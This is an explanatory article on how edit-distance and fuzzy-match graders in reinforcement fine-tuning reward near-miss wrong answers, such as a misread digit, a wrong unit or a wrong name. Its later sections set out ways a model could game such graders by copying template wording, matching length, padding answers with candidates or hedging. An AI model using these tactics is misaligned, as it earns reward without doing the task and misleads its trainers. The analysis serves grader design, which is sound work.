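# Edit-Distance Graders in Reinforcement Fine-Tuning and the Credit They Give to Wrong Answers

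## How reinforcement fine-tuning uses graders that compare text

Reinforcement fine-tuning adapts a language model to a particular task after its general training. The model samples several answers to a question, a grader scores each one, usually from 0 to 1, and the training algorithm makes the model more likely to produce the higher-scoring answers. Supervised fine-tuning, the simpler alternative, trains the model to reproduce fixed example answers, whereas reinforcement fine-tuning needs only a way to tell better answers from worse ones. The applications in OpenAI's *Reinforcement fine-tuning use cases* are mostly narrow tasks with checkable results, such as assigning medical codes or finding excerpts that support a legal claim.

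The customer defines the grader, which is either a program or a second model with instructions. It usually compares the answer from the model being trained with a reference answer, the correct answer that the customer has stored with the question. Some graders use an exact check, which gives 1 if the two strings match and 0 if they don't. Others give a similarity reward, a score that rises as the answer's text gets closer to the reference. Edit-distance graders base this reward on the number of single-character changes needed to turn the answer into the reference, and fewer changes earn a higher score.

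### The training loop

OpenAI's *Reinforcement fine-tuning* describes a process in which the customer writes a grader, uploads a set of prompts and holds some of them back for validation. OpenAI suggests starting with between several dozen and a few hundred examples. For each prompt, the platform samples several responses, runs the grader on every response, and applies a policy-gradient update, a small change to the model's weights that makes high-scoring responses more likely and low-scoring ones less likely. The cycle continues until the training data run out or the customer stops the job at a saved checkpoint.

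Only the grader has access to the reference answer. The model receives just a score, so it cannot learn from that score any distinction the grader fails to make. The models are reasoning models, which write out a chain of thought before they answer, and training reinforces both the chain of thought and the answer when the score is high. If a model misreads a document and still scores well, training reinforces the misreading.

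Answers to the same prompt must also receive different scores, because identical scores provide no basis for favoring one answer over another. OpenAI therefore warns that the method does not help a model that already gets the lowest or highest possible score on its task. Similarity rewards are appealing largely because they help produce different scores.

### One invoice question

Suppose the prompt contains an invoice and asks for the total amount due, and the reference answer is "1,480.00 EUR". The model samples five answers, and the table shows how three graders would score them. The similarity column uses Levenshtein similarity, which is 1 − d/L, where d is the smallest number of single-character insertions, deletions and substitutions that turn one string into the other, and L is the length of the longer string.

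| Sampled answer | Is it right? | Exact check on the raw text | Levenshtein similarity | Exact check after normalization |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,480.00 EUR | Yes | 1 | 1.00 | 1 |
| 1,430.00 EUR | No, one digit misread | 0 | 0.92 | 0 |
| 1,480.00 USD | No, wrong currency | 0 | 0.75 | 0 |
| 1480 EUR | Yes, in a plainer format | 0 | 0.67 | 1 |
| 1,233.33 EUR | No, the amount before tax | 0 | 0.58 | 0 |

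The answers with the misread digit and the wrong currency look almost like the reference but are wrong. Both score higher than "1480 EUR", which is correct but in a plainer format. The five similarity scores average 0.78, so a training method that favours above-average answers would reinforce the answer with the misread digit and weaken "1480 EUR". If the model had not produced the first answer in the table, the answer with the misread digit would have scored highest.

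An exact check on the raw text refuses credit to "1480 EUR", even though the answer is correct. This error is a wrong rejection, while giving credit to a wrong answer is a wrong acceptance. A normalized exact check avoids both errors here by converting each string to a standard form before the comparison, in this case the number 1480 and the currency code EUR. However, someone has to write the conversion and decide what counts as the same amount. A similarity grader takes one line of configuration, which probably explains some of its popularity.

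### The graders on offer

OpenAI's *Graders* describes, with sample code, the several types of grader that customers of its service could choose from. A string check returns 0 or 1. It can test whether the answer equals the reference, differs from it, or contains it, and only the containment test has a version that ignores capitalization. No option ignores a thousands separator or a trailing zero, so the built-in exact check compares the raw text and can reject a correct answer because it is formatted differently from the reference.

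A text similarity grader scores how close a model's answer is to a reference answer. Its options include BLEU and ROUGE, older metrics from machine translation and summarization that count shared words and word sequences. Another option, fuzzy_match, compares the strings with RapidFuzz, an open-source library for approximate string matching, but OpenAI does not specify which of RapidFuzz's several formulas it uses. OpenAI recommends text similarity graders for open-ended responses, such as when experts have written the reference answers as paragraphs, which are very different from an invoice total.

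With a Python grader, the customer supplies a function that takes the model's output and the stored data and returns a number. This is the most flexible deterministic grader, and a customer could use it to write the normalization that the string check lacks. OpenAI's example uses it for fuzzy matching instead. The function returns RapidFuzz's WRatio, a composite similarity score, and OpenAI tests it on the answer "fuzzy wuzzy was a bear" against the reference "fuzzy wuzzy had no hair". The answer scores about 0.76, even though it makes a different claim from the reference.

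A model grader passes the answer to a second language model, with a prompt that explains how to score it. OpenAI intends model graders for open-ended answers that code cannot judge.

A combined grader merges the scores of several other graders with an arithmetic formula. In OpenAI's example, the model extracts a person's name and email address. An exact check scores the email, fuzzy_match scores the name, and the final grade is the average of the two. OpenAI explains that the email has to be exactly right, while the name may contain some misspellings. Treating the fields differently is sensible, but fuzzy_match measures only how similar the text is, so it doesn't distinguish a misspelling from another person's name. If the reference is "John Doe" and the model extracts "Jane Doe" with the right email, RapidFuzz's basic ratio gives the name 0.75 and the combined grade is 0.88. The example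 sets a pass threshold of 0.9 for the name, but according to OpenAI, the name still contributes a score anywhere from 0 to 1 rather than a pass or fail.

Microsoft sells reinforcement fine-tuning of OpenAI models through its own cloud. The schema in Microsoft's *Reinforcement fine-tuning* is almost identical to OpenAI's, including the name fuzzy_match and the version number of the RapidFuzz library. Microsoft recommends its text comparison graders, both exact and fuzzy, when the output must be a definitive label or resemble a known answer.

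Not all hosted services offer fuzzy matching. Seekr's SeekrFlow platform trains with group relative policy optimization, which scores a group of answers to the same prompt against one another. According to Seekr's *Reinforcement tuning*, its text similarity grader offers only BLEU and ROUGE, with no edit-distance option. Seekr also provides a ready-made numerical grader, which OpenAI and Microsoft do not. It returns 1 if the output is numerically equal to the reference and 0 otherwise. This gives customers a normalized exact check for bare numbers without having to write one, although a currency would still need its own check. Customers can combine graders by weight, and by default 10% of the reward is for using the correct output format, regardless of the answer.

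### The advice to use a smooth score

A customer who chose fuzzy matching for an extraction task could reasonably think they were following OpenAI's advice. The first design tip in OpenAI's guide to graders is "Produce a smooth score, not a pass/fail stamp", because, according to OpenAI, a score that changes gradually as answers improve helps the optimizer identify which changes matter. OpenAI also advises that extraction tasks typically benefit from precise, continuous grading. It lists fuzzy text-matching metrics among the suitable methods, along with numeric accuracy checks and span-level F1 scores, which measure how much the extracted passage overlaps with the correct one.

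This advice addresses a real problem. If a task is so hard that all of the sampled answers to most prompts are wrong, an exact check gives them all 0 and the model learns nothing from those prompts. A score with more gradations can distinguish nearly correct answers from hopeless ones, giving training a signal to start from. In a list of best practices from April, Microsoft (2026) similarly warns that rewards that are too sparse or too uniform produce weak learning signals.

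But the argument depends on the phrase "as answers improve". An edit-distance score changes gradually as more characters match, and whether that means the answer has improved depends on the field. In a paragraph of explanation, more shared text may well go with more shared content. OpenAI's examples of extraction outputs include medical codes, legal citations and financial metrics, where a single character can change the meaning entirely. E10.9 and E11.9 are the diagnosis codes for type 1 and type 2 diabetes without complications. They differ in one character out of five, so the wrong code has a Levenshtein similarity of 0.8 to the right one. OpenAI does not say which of its suggested methods suits which kind of field, so a reader could conclude that fuzzy matching and numeric checks are interchangeable.

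Fuzzy matching fits poorly with some of OpenAI's other advice. OpenAI asks that tasks be guess-proof, because a lucky guess can earn a reward for bad reasoning. With a similarity reward, even a wrong guess can earn credit. The pre-tax amount in the invoice example earned 0.58, largely because it had a comma, a decimal point and the right currency code in the right places.

Microsoft's list is more specific about short answers. Microsoft recommends using the simplest grader that works, and choosing a string match over a model or Python grader when the answer must match exactly, as with a number or a multiple-choice letter. This advice fits the invoice better than a general preference for smoothness, but a raw string match would still reject "1480 EUR" unless the prompt or output format required the model to write amounts in one way.

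OpenAI and Microsoft both warn about reward hacking, in which a model finds a way to score highly without doing the task well. OpenAI suggests detecting it in model graders by comparing the grader's scores with evaluations by human experts. The same test would work for a similarity grader, since an accountant would reject near misses that the grader scores at 0.92. Microsoft also tells customers to compare the average reward on the training and validation data, and to suspect reward hacking if the two diverge significantly. This test is much weaker for a similarity grader because the same grader produces both averages, so a model that learns to write well-formatted wrong amounts could raise them together. Elsewhere, Microsoft lists a more useful symptom, that evaluation scores improve while the visible quality of the output gets worse, but someone has to read the outputs to notice it.

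### What is still available in December 2026

OpenAI is closing its fine-tuning service in stages, according to the timetable in its *Deprecations* page. Organizations that had never fine-tuned a model lost access on May 7, 2026. On July 2, those that had not used a fine-tuned model in the previous 60 days lost the ability to create new jobs. The remaining customers can create jobs until January 6, 2027. As of August 2026, the timetable also scheduled o4-mini and its fine-tuned versions to shut down on October 23, and the evals platform, which used the same graders to test models, to shut down on November 30.

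The later notices mostly confirm these dates. On November 18, OpenAI listed the evals platform as read-only, with the shutdown still set for November 30, and kept January 6 as the last date for new fine-tuning jobs. It no longer listed o4-mini among upcoming shutdowns, which is consistent with the model having been retired on schedule, although the notice does not say so. OpenAI offered reinforcement fine-tuning only on o4-mini, so if the model was retired in October, the January deadline probably matters little for this kind of training because customers would have had no model left to train.

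Microsoft's service should last longer. Its June 2026 documentation lists two models for reinforcement fine-tuning, o4-mini and GPT-5, the second of which Microsoft announced in May and offers by invitation only. Under a retirement schedule from the same month, the base o4-mini retires on October 16, 2026, but existing customers can keep training it until at least April 16, 2027, and run the resulting models until October 16, 2027. The base GPT-5 retires on February 6, 2027. If Microsoft has kept to these dates, only existing customers can still start an o4-mini job with a fuzzy_match grader in December 2026.

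OpenAI's fuzzy grader option may be gone within a year or so, but the practice does not depend on it. RapidFuzz is free software, OpenAI's Python version of the grader is a function of three statements, and anyone who trains an open-weight model on their own machines can use the same function as the reward. They will also have the same reasons to choose it, because exact checks on raw text reject some correct answers, and a pass/fail grader can't distinguish between answers to a hard task when all of them fail.

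## What the formulas pay for a wrong digit, unit or name

OpenAI does not say which RapidFuzz function fuzzy_match calls, so a customer cannot tell from the guide exactly what score a given wrong answer will get. But the possibilities are limited, because RapidFuzz's ratio functions are all based on the Indel ratio, a formula closely related to the Levenshtein similarity in the invoice example. Both are easy to calculate by hand for short strings, and many extraction tasks have short answers.

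### Two ways to count edits

The Levenshtein distance used in the invoice example is the smallest number of single-character insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn one string into another. Suppose the reference answer is "15 mg" and the model writes "75 mcg". Changing the 1 to a 7 and inserting a c turns the reference into the model's answer, so the distance is 2. The longer string has six characters, counting the space, which makes the Levenshtein similarity 1 − 2/6, or 0.667.

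For longer strings, a program finds the minimum by building up from the beginnings of the two strings. Let D(i, j) be the distance between the first i characters of one string and the first j characters of the other. Then D(i, j) is the smallest of these values:

- D(i−1, j) + 1, which corresponds to a deletion
- D(i, j−1) + 1, which corresponds to an insertion
- D(i−1, j−1) + c, where c is 0 if the two latest characters match and 1 if they need a substitution

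A substitution adds 1 to the edit distance whether it changes the first digit of an amount or a letter in the middle of a long word, because the calculation doesn't account for what a character means.

The Indel ratio counts only insertions and deletions, so replacing a character takes two edits. Turning "15 mg" into "75 mcg" takes one deletion (the 1) and two insertions (the 7 and the c). The formula divides these three edits by the combined length of both strings, which is 11, and subtracts the result from 1, giving 1 − 3/11, or 0.727. RapidFuzz's *fuzz_impl.hpp* normalizes distances the same way, on a scale of 0 to 100.

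An equivalent and often quicker way to calculate the Indel ratio uses the longest common subsequence, which is the longest series of characters that appears in both strings in the same order, with gaps allowed. Here it is "5 mg", which has four characters. Every character outside it needs one deletion or insertion, so the Indel ratio is twice the subsequence's length divided by the combined length of the two strings, or 8/11. The answer "75 mcg" is one two-hundredth of the correct dose, but it gets nearly three-quarters of full credit from the Indel ratio and about two-thirds from the other formula.

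The two formulas give the same score when one character is wrong. If the reference has n characters and the answer differs by one substitution, the Levenshtein similarity is 1 − 1/n. The longest common subsequence has n − 1 characters, so the Indel ratio is 2(n − 1)/2n. Both equal (n − 1)/n, so the same error gets more credit in a longer string. An answer with one wrong digit scores 0.75 for a four-digit year and 0.95 for a 20-digit reference number.

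The formulas score swapped neighbouring digits differently. Writing "$4,530.00" for "$4,350.00" takes two substitutions, so the Levenshtein similarity is 1 − 2/9, or 0.778. With Indel distance, moving a digit past its neighbour takes one deletion and one insertion, so the ratio is 8/9, or 0.889. RapidFuzz's basic ratio uses Indel distance, so it penalizes a swap the same as a single wrong digit.

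### Near misses beside correct answers in another form

The table compares near misses with correct answers written differently from the reference. All scores are Indel ratios on the raw text.

| Reference answer | Near miss | Score | Correct answer in another form | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $4,350.00 | $4,850.00 | 0.889 | 4350 | 0.615 |
| 5 mg | 5 mcg | 0.889 | 5000 mcg | 0.667 |
| 2024-03-12 | 2024-03-13 | 0.900 | 12 March 2024 | 0.348 |
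| -12 | 12 | 0.800 | -12.0 | 0.750 |
| hydroxyzine | hydralazine | 0.727 | Atarax | 0.235 |
| E10.9 | E11.9 | 0.800 | E109 | 0.889 |

We assume the field containing the amount "4350" is always in dollars. Hydroxyzine is an antihistamine and Atarax is one of its brand names, whereas hydralazine is a drug for high blood pressure. The last row contains the diabetes codes from the previous section, with the correct code written without its decimal point.

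In the first five rows, the wrong answer scores higher than the right one. This reversed order is a more serious problem than the high scores. If near misses scored 0.9 but every correct answer scored higher, training would still favor the correct answers, because it compares answers to the same prompt. A customer could make the scores harsher, but no rescaling that preserves their order can make the right answer score higher than the wrong one. Squaring the scores, for example, would turn 0.889 into 0.790, but it would also turn the 0.615 for "4350" into 0.379.

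The diabetes codes show that a wrong answer does not always outscore a correct one. Suppose a correct answer omits k of the reference's n characters and is otherwise identical. Its Indel ratio is 1 − k/(2n − k), while an answer with one wrong character scores 1 − 1/n. For strings longer than one character, the correct answer scores higher if it omits one character and lower if it omits two or more. Against "$4,350.00", the answer "4,350.00" omits only the dollar sign and scores 0.941, more than the 0.889 for "$4,850.00". The answer "4350.00" also omits the comma and scores 0.875.

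Extra characters lower the score slightly less than missing ones. A correct answer can add two characters to the reference and still outscore an answer with one substitution, but with three extra characters it scores lower if the reference is longer than three characters. Some wrong answers are harder to outscore because they differ from the reference by only one inserted character. If the reference is "5 mg", the answer "5 mcg" is off by a factor of a thousand but scores 8/9, higher than any correct answer that leaves out even one character.

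Levenshtein similarity also scores the wrong answer above the correct one, and it widens the gap in both cases. The wrong amount, "$4,850.00", gets the same 0.889, while the correct "4350" drops to 0.444. For the doses, the wrong "5 mcg" gets 0.800 and the correct "5000 mcg" gets 0.500.

These hand-picked pairs show how the formula scores such answers, but not how often they occur. Calculation also can't show whether a model will learn to make these errors, because that depends on what the model samples during training. If a prompt fixes the format so strictly that every correct answer matches the reference, every correct answer scores 1 and no near miss scores higher. The risk is greater when the model's correct answers vary in form or when it rarely answers correctly.

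### RapidFuzz's other functions

RapidFuzz's basic function, ratio, is the Indel ratio multiplied by 100. The library's example compares "this is a test" with "this is a test!". The strings have 14 and 15 characters, so the score is 100 × 2 × 14/29, or 96.55. Other functions in the library are more lenient about differences in length or word order. Users need them for jobs such as matching customer records with inconsistent spelling, but in a grader they create more ways to reward wrong answers. Their scores appear below on a scale of 0 to 1, as a grader would use them.

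The function partial_ratio looks for the part of the longer string that best matches the shorter one and returns the ratio for that part alone. The sentence with the extra exclamation mark now scores 1. So does "150 mg" against the reference "50 mg", because the answer contains the whole reference. An answer contained in the reference also scores 1, as "0" does against "$4,350.00".

RapidFuzz's token_sort_ratio sorts the words of each string alphabetically before it computes the ratio. This helps match "Doe John" with "John Doe", but it also makes the case names "Smith v. Jones" and "Jones v. Smith" identical.

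The function token_set_ratio ignores repeated words and compares the words that two strings share with the words that they don't. According to RapidFuzz's documentation, it returns 100 if one string is a subset of the other, and only explicit disagreement lowers the score. A medical grader based on it would give full credit to "chest pain" when the reference is "no chest pain".

Even explicit disagreement may lower the score very little. RapidFuzz's example compares "fuzzy was a bear but not a dog" with a sentence that has "cat" in place of "dog", and the score is 0.923. The code of FuzzyWuzzy, an older library on which RapidFuzz is based, shows why. A function in *fuzz.py* (Cohen, 2011) builds three strings: the shared words alone, the shared words plus the rest of the first string, and the shared words plus the rest of the second. It computes the ratio for each pair and keeps the highest.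 In the example, the shared words take up 24 characters and each of the longer strings 28, so comparing the shared words with either longer string gives 48/52, or 0.923. Comparing the two longer strings, which differ only in "dog" and "cat", gives 0.893, which the function discards.

### WRatio and the invoice

OpenAI's sample Python grader calls WRatio, which combines the others. RapidFuzz's documentation describes it only as a weighted ratio based on the other algorithms, but Cohen's code sets out the steps:

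1. Preprocess both strings and compute their basic ratio.
2. If one string is less than 1.5 times as long as the other, also compute token_sort_ratio and token_set_ratio, and multiply each by 0.95.
3. If one string is at least 1.5 times as long, use the partial versions of these functions and partial_ratio itself. Multiply the results by 0.9, or by 0.6 if one string is more than eight times as long, and multiply the word-based ones by 0.95 as well.
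4. Return the highest result.

RapidFuzz appears to follow the same steps. Bachmann (2026) states in *rapidfuzz 3.14.6* that the library uses FuzzyWuzzy's similarity calculations, and the published examples fit the weights. WRatio gives "this is a test" and "this is a new test!!!" a score of 85.5, which is 100 × 0.95 × 0.9. When preprocessing removes the exclamation marks, the lengths are close enough for step 2 and the score rises to 95.0.

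In the example that scored 85.5, neither set of words contains the other, because "test" and "test!!!" count as different words. The score is still high because the partial version of token_set_ratio compares the shared words with a string that contains them, so it returns 100 if the two strings have even one word in common. If one string is between 1.5 and 8 times as long as the other, a single shared word is therefore enough for a WRatio of at least 0.855.

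The next table shows the results of these steps for the invoice, where the reference answer is "1,480.00 EUR", alongside the basic ratio. The last two answers are new.

| Answer | Is it right? | Basic ratio on the raw text | WRatio after preprocessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,430.00 EUR | No, one digit misread | 0.917 | 0.917 |
| 1,480.00 USD | No, wrong currency | 0.833 | 0.833 |
| 1480 EUR | Yes | 0.800 | 0.855 |
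| 1,233.33 EUR | No, the amount before tax | 0.583 | 0.583 |
| 9 EUR | No | 0.471 | 0.855 |
| EUR | No, there is no amount | 0.400 | 0.900 |

The basic ratio ranks the answers in the same order as the Levenshtein scores in the earlier invoice table, with two wrong answers above "1480 EUR". WRatio moves "1480 EUR" above the answer in dollars but makes worse errors on other answers. "9 EUR" scores the same as the correct answer because both share the word "EUR" with a much longer reference. The currency code alone scores 0.900 because the reference contains it whole. WRatio returns the highest of its results, so each extra comparison can raise a score but never lower it.

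These WRatio figures are hand calculations based on Cohen's steps, and the real grader could differ in some detail. A customer with access to the service can check them using a call in OpenAI's guide that runs a grader on a single answer and reference. The same call could show whether fuzzy_match uses the basic ratio or WRatio, because the answer "EUR" would earn 0.40 with the basic ratio and 0.90 with WRatio.

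### What preprocessing hides

OpenAI's sample Python grader passes RapidFuzz's standard preprocessing function, default_process, to WRatio. The function replaces every character that is not a letter, digit or underscore with a space, trims the spaces at both ends, and converts the rest to lower case (Bachmann, 2022, *utils.py*).

This normalization turns "-12" into "12", so the sample grader would give a score of 1 to an answer that reports a loss as a profit. It also makes the blood groups "A+" and "A-" identical, since both become "a", and does the same to the laboratory results "<5" and ">5" and the amounts "$50" and "€50". Converting to lower case removes the difference between "5 MW" (five megawatts) and "5 mW" (five milliwatts), which is a factor of a billion.

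The function mishandles numbers with separators. It turns "4,350" into "4 350", which doesn't match "4350", so a correct answer without the comma still gets only partial credit. It also turns "4.350" into "4 350", so if the point marks a decimal, the grader gives full credit to an answer that is a thousand times too small.

Leaving out preprocessing would make a correct answer in capitals look like a nearly complete failure. In an example from Bachmann, WRatio gives "this is a word" and "THIS IS A WORD" a score of 21.4 without preprocessing, because only the spaces match, and 100 with it.

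It is not clear which of these problems applies to fuzzy_match. Before version 3.0.0, released in April 2023, RapidFuzz functions such as WRatio preprocessed their input by default. According to the RapidFuzz changelog, they now do so only if the caller enables it. OpenAI lists RapidFuzz 3.10.1 among the packages for Python graders. With that version and its default settings, fuzzy_match would keep signs and symbols and penalize differences in capitalization, but OpenAI doesn't document which version or settings fuzzy_match uses. Testing "$50" against "€50" would also help, because this pair scores 1 only if the grader preprocesses its input.

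### Whether a threshold helps

A grader that gives credit only to similarity scores of at least t can still accept wrong answers. If the reference has n characters, an answer with one wrong character scores (n − 1)/n, so it passes when n is at least 1/(1 − t). Any such answer therefore passes a threshold of 0.9 if the reference has at least 10 characters, and a threshold of 0.95 if it has at least 20.

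This makes the effect of a threshold depend on the length of the answer, which usually has nothing to do with how serious an error is. At 0.9, the grader would reject one wrong digit in "$4,350.00", which has nine characters, but accept one in "$14,350.00", which has ten. It would also accept any date in the form "2024-03-12" with one wrong digit. A German bank account number in the international format has 22 characters, so it would score 0.955 with one wrong digit and pass even at 0.95.

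An answer with an inserted character can pass with an even shorter reference. Under the Indel ratio, adding one character to an n-character reference gives a score of 2n/(2n + 1), which is at least 0.9 when n is 5 or more. If the reference is "50 mg", the answer "500 mg" scores 0.909 and passes, although it is ten times the dose.

The threshold also rejects correct answers that score low. At 0.9, none of the correct answers in the near-miss table would receive any credit, including "E109". Lowering the threshold to 0.615 would admit "4350", but also every near miss in the table. When a wrong answer scores above a right one, any threshold that accepts the right answer accepts the wrong one too. A customer could instead raise the threshold until no near miss passes. For a reference of n characters, that means going above 2n/(2n + 1), where only an answer identical to the reference passes and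 the grader is equivalent to a raw exact check.

A threshold is no better at separating misspelled names from wrong ones. In OpenAI's example, which averages the scores for a name and an email, suppose the model extracts "Joan Doe" instead of "John Doe" and gets the email right. If fuzzy_match uses the basic ratio, the name scores 7/8, or 0.875, and the record scores 0.9375. Naming a different person lowers the record's score by only about six percentage points. In a record of ten equally weighted fields, with the other nine correct, the same error would lower it by just over one.

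The misspelling "Jhon Doe" also scores 0.875, so no threshold can accept "Jhon" and reject "Joan". One wrong letter lowers the score even less in a longer name. "Christine Rodriguez" scores 0.947 against "Christina Rodriguez", so it would pass the example's threshold of 0.9 even if it were a different person's name.

This threshold, a setting called pass_threshold, probably doesn't affect training, because OpenAI describes the name as earning partial credit. OpenAI's guide doesn't explain the setting, and its API reference doesn't list it for the text similarity grader, which has only a name, type, input, reference and metric. Microsoft includes pass_threshold in its schema, also without an explanation, but omits it from the text similarity grader in its combined example.

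The pass_threshold setting probably decides which answers count as passes in an evaluation report, because OpenAI used the same graders for evaluation and training. None of the documentation confirms this. A customer who sets it to 0.9, expecting "Joan Doe" to earn nothing for the name, may therefore be training on a score of 0.875.

Anyone who wants a threshold in training can add one to the grader. OpenAI's formulas for combined graders support rounding down, so floor(name + 0.1) gives 1 for a name score of at least 0.9 and 0 for anything lower. In a Python grader, RapidFuzz's score_cutoff setting returns 0 for scores below a chosen value and leaves other scores unchanged. With either method and a threshold of 0.9, both "Joan Doe" and "Jhon Doe" would earn nothing for the name.

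## What a model gains by copying wording, matching length and hedging

The reference answers so far have been bare values such as "$4,350.00", in which most characters carry information. Some customers store whole sentences instead, often because a person wrote the references as replies to a question. If every reference begins "The total amount due is", a model can earn some credit on every invoice by writing those words, without reading the amount.

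### The floor under a copied sentence

A template is wording that recurs across reference answers and carries no information about the particular case. Suppose a reference has n characters, T of them from the template, and an answer of the same length copies the template but replaces the rest with a different value. The template is then a common subsequence, so the longest common subsequence has at least T characters and the Indel ratio is at least 2T/2n, or T/n. Levenshtein similarity is also at least T/n, because replacing the value takes at most n − T substitutions.

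The reference "The total amount due is $4,350.00." has 34 characters. The template takes up 25 of them, including spaces and the final full stop, so the floor is 25/34, or 0.735. The table shows the scores for various answers.

| Answer | Is it right? | Indel ratio |
|---|---|---|
| The total amount due is $4,350.00. | Yes | 1.000 |
| The total amount due is $4,850.00. | No, one wrong digit | 0.971 |
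| The total amount due is not $4,350.00. | No, it denies the right amount | 0.944 |
| The amount due is $4,350.00. | Yes | 0.903 |
| The total amount due is. | No, there is no amount | 0.828 |
| The total amount due is $9,182.67. | No, every digit is wrong | 0.824 |
| The total amount due is unknown. | No | 0.758 |
| You owe $4,350.00. | Yes | 0.577 |
| $4,350.00 | Yes | 0.419 |
| 4350 | Yes | 0.211 |

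The amount "$9,182.67" shares no digits with the correct one, but its dollar sign, comma and decimal point match, which raises the answer's score from 0.735 to 0.824. An answer that stops before the amount scores slightly higher still, because the Indel ratio counts a wrong character as two edits and a missing character as one. All five wrong answers score above both the bare correct amount and "You owe $4,350.00."

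A model that starts by giving bare amounts can raise its score far more by learning the sentence template than by learning to read the last digit. Adding the template to "$4,350.00" raises the score by 0.581, while correcting one digit inside the sentence raises it by 0.029, about a twentieth as much. The imbalance grows as the reference gets longer. If the reference is a 200-character reply containing one nine-character amount, an answer that matches the wording but gives a wrong amount of the same length scores at least 191/200, or 0.955. With only one wrong digit, it scores 0.995.

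The model can learn the reference's template from the scores alone, without access to the reference. "You owe $4,350.00." scores higher than the bare amount, and "The amount due is $4,350.00." scores higher still, because each step brings the wording closer to the customer's. The smooth score that OpenAI recommends rewards each of these steps, but they lead towards a phrase rather than a correct amount.

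Even a large amount of credit for template wording does little damage to the ranking if every sampled answer receives it. When the prompt dictates the sentence, all the answers contain the template and only the value separates them, although the differences in score are small. The ranking goes wrong when only some answers use the template, because the wording can then affect the score more than the value does.

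### The ceiling that length sets

The bare amount, "$4,350.00", scores low because it is short. A common subsequence can't be longer than the shorter of the two strings, so the Indel ratio between an answer of m characters and a reference of n characters can't exceed 2·min(m, n)/(m + n). For nine characters against 34, the maximum is 18/43, or 0.419, which is the score the bare amount gets.

Levenshtein similarity penalizes differences in length more than the Indel ratio does. The distance between two strings is at least the difference in their lengths, so strings of lengths m and n can score at most min(m, n)/max(m, n). The bare amount scores 9/34, or 0.265. An answer half or twice as long as the reference can score at most 0.667 by the Indel ratio and 0.5 by Levenshtein similarity. At a quarter or four times the length, the limits are 0.4 and 0.25.

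Answers that are too long lose as much credit as ones that are too short. If the model shows its working in a 200-character reply that quotes the reference word for word, the reply's Indel ratio is 68/234, or 0.291. The template with every digit wrong scores nearly three times that. A model can therefore raise the highest score it can get by learning how long the references usually are, before it gets any of the values right.

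### Padding and lists

The basic ratio in RapidFuzz rewards an answer for being close to the reference's length, but token_set_ratio gives full marks whenever all of one string's words appear in the other. A model can therefore add any amount of text to an answer that contains all the reference's words without lowering its score.

Suppose the reference is "$4,350.00" and a model answers "$4,350.00 $4,850.00 $9,182.67", listing all three amounts on the invoice that could be the total. The answer's basic ratio is 18/38, or 0.474, but token_set_ratio gives it full marks. By Cohen's steps, WRatio, the function in OpenAI's sample grader, gives it 0.90. Copying the whole invoice would also earn full marks from token_set_ratio, provided the correct amount appears as a separate word.

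The subset rule also gives a score of 1 to an answer whose words all appear in the reference. If the reference is the 34-character sentence, the answer "The total amount due is" scores 1 because it contains five of the six words, leaving out only the figure. A model trained on this score could pad its answers or leave out the value without penalty.

Without preprocessing, the words have to match down to the punctuation, so "$4,350.00" and "$4,350.00." count as different words. That makes padding a little less reliable, but honest answers lose matches in the same way. Changing libraries may not help either, because Abydos, another collection of string-comparison functions, includes a token-set score that takes the best of the same three comparisons as Cohen's code.

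### What unrelated digits earn

An answer can also earn credit by chance. Two random strings of digits, compared position by position, match in about one place in ten. Their Indel ratio is higher because it is based on the longest common subsequence, which can skip characters in either string to line up matches further along.

For two strings of the same length, the Indel ratio is the length of their longest common subsequence divided by the length of either string. Václav Chvátal and David Sankoff began studying the average ratio for random strings in 1975. They proved that this average converges to a constant as the strings get longer, and that the constant depends only on the number of symbols in the alphabet. Nobody knows the exact values of these Chvátal–Sankoff constants, but researchers have bounded and measured them.

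For ten symbols, *Improved Lower Bounds on the Expected Length of Longest Common Subsequences* (Heineman, Miller and colleagues, 2024) proves that the constant is at least 0.393. An older paper, *Bounding the Expected Length of Longest Common Subsequences and Forests* (Baeza-Yates, Gavaldà and colleagues), lists 0.535 as the best upper bound then known. It also reports an average of 0.474 over ten trials with strings of 100,000 characters. A long string of random digits therefore gets nearly half of full credit when graded against another, unrelated string of random digits.

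Smaller alphabets give higher scores. In the same experiments, the average was 0.654 for four symbols, the size of the DNA alphabet, and 0.812 for two. The score falls slowly as the alphabet grows. Kiwi, Loebl and Matoušek prove in *Expected length of the longest common subsequence for large alphabets* that the constant for k symbols approaches 2/√k as k grows, so quadrupling a large alphabet roughly halves the score. The formula is inaccurate for digits, since it would give 0.632 for ten symbols.

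Short random strings score below the constants on average. The average is 0.1 for two random digits and 0.176 for two random two-digit strings. According to Baeza-Yates and colleagues, the constant is the least upper bound of the averages over all lengths, so an invented 20-digit account number should score between 0.176 and 0.474 on average. Levenshtein similarity is never higher than the Indel ratio for strings of equal length, so the upper limit applies to it too.

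The same reasoning shows that matching the reference's length helps even random answers, if the strings are long. Joining a random pair of strings with lengths m and n end to end with a second pair with lengths n and m gives two strings of m + n characters each. Their longest common subsequence is at least as long as the sum of the two original pairs' longest common subsequences. The equal-length strings therefore score at least as well on average as the unequal ones. With very short references, a longer answer can score higher. Against a random two-digit reference, two random digits average 0.176 and five average 0.208.

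Researchers originally wanted these constants for calibration. If two DNA sequences share a much longer subsequence than chance would produce, the resemblance is probably not a coincidence. A customer could likewise subtract the chance level from a grader's scores, so that an unrelated number earned about 0. But this would preserve the order of the scores, so near misses would keep the same rank.

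### Hedging between possible answers

Scoring by similarity also affects what a model should answer when it is unsure, even when the reference is only four digits long. Suppose the model has to read the year a company was founded from a poor scan. It believes the year is 1948 with probability 0.4, 1966 with probability 0.3 and 1976 with probability 0.3. The expected score of an answer is its average similarity to the possible years, weighted by their probabilities.

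| Answer | Expected score from an exact check | Expected Levenshtein similarity |
|---|---|---|
| 1948 | 0.4 | 0.700 |
| 1966 | 0.3 | 0.725 |
| 1976 | 0.3 | 0.725 |
| 1946 | 0 | 0.750 |

The answer "1948" earns 1 if it is right and 0.5 if the year is 1966 or 1976, which averages to 0.70. "1946" is certainly wrong, but it earns 0.75 whatever the truth is, because it differs by one digit from each of the three possible years. It combines the most probable digit in each position. The third digit is more likely to be 4 than 6 or 7, and the last is more likely to be 6 than 8, although the model gives no probability to a year with both.

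An exact check does not reward this compromise. An answer's expected score is its probability of being right, so the best answer is always the most probable one. Over a thousand equally ambiguous scans, a model that wrote "1948" would be right about 400 times, while one that wrote "1946" would never be right but would have the higher average similarity.

The Indel ratio gives the four answers in the table the same expected scores as Levenshtein similarity, but it also rewards answers of the wrong length. "19486" isn't a year, yet its expected score is 0.756 because it contains all of "1948" and three digits of each of the other years.

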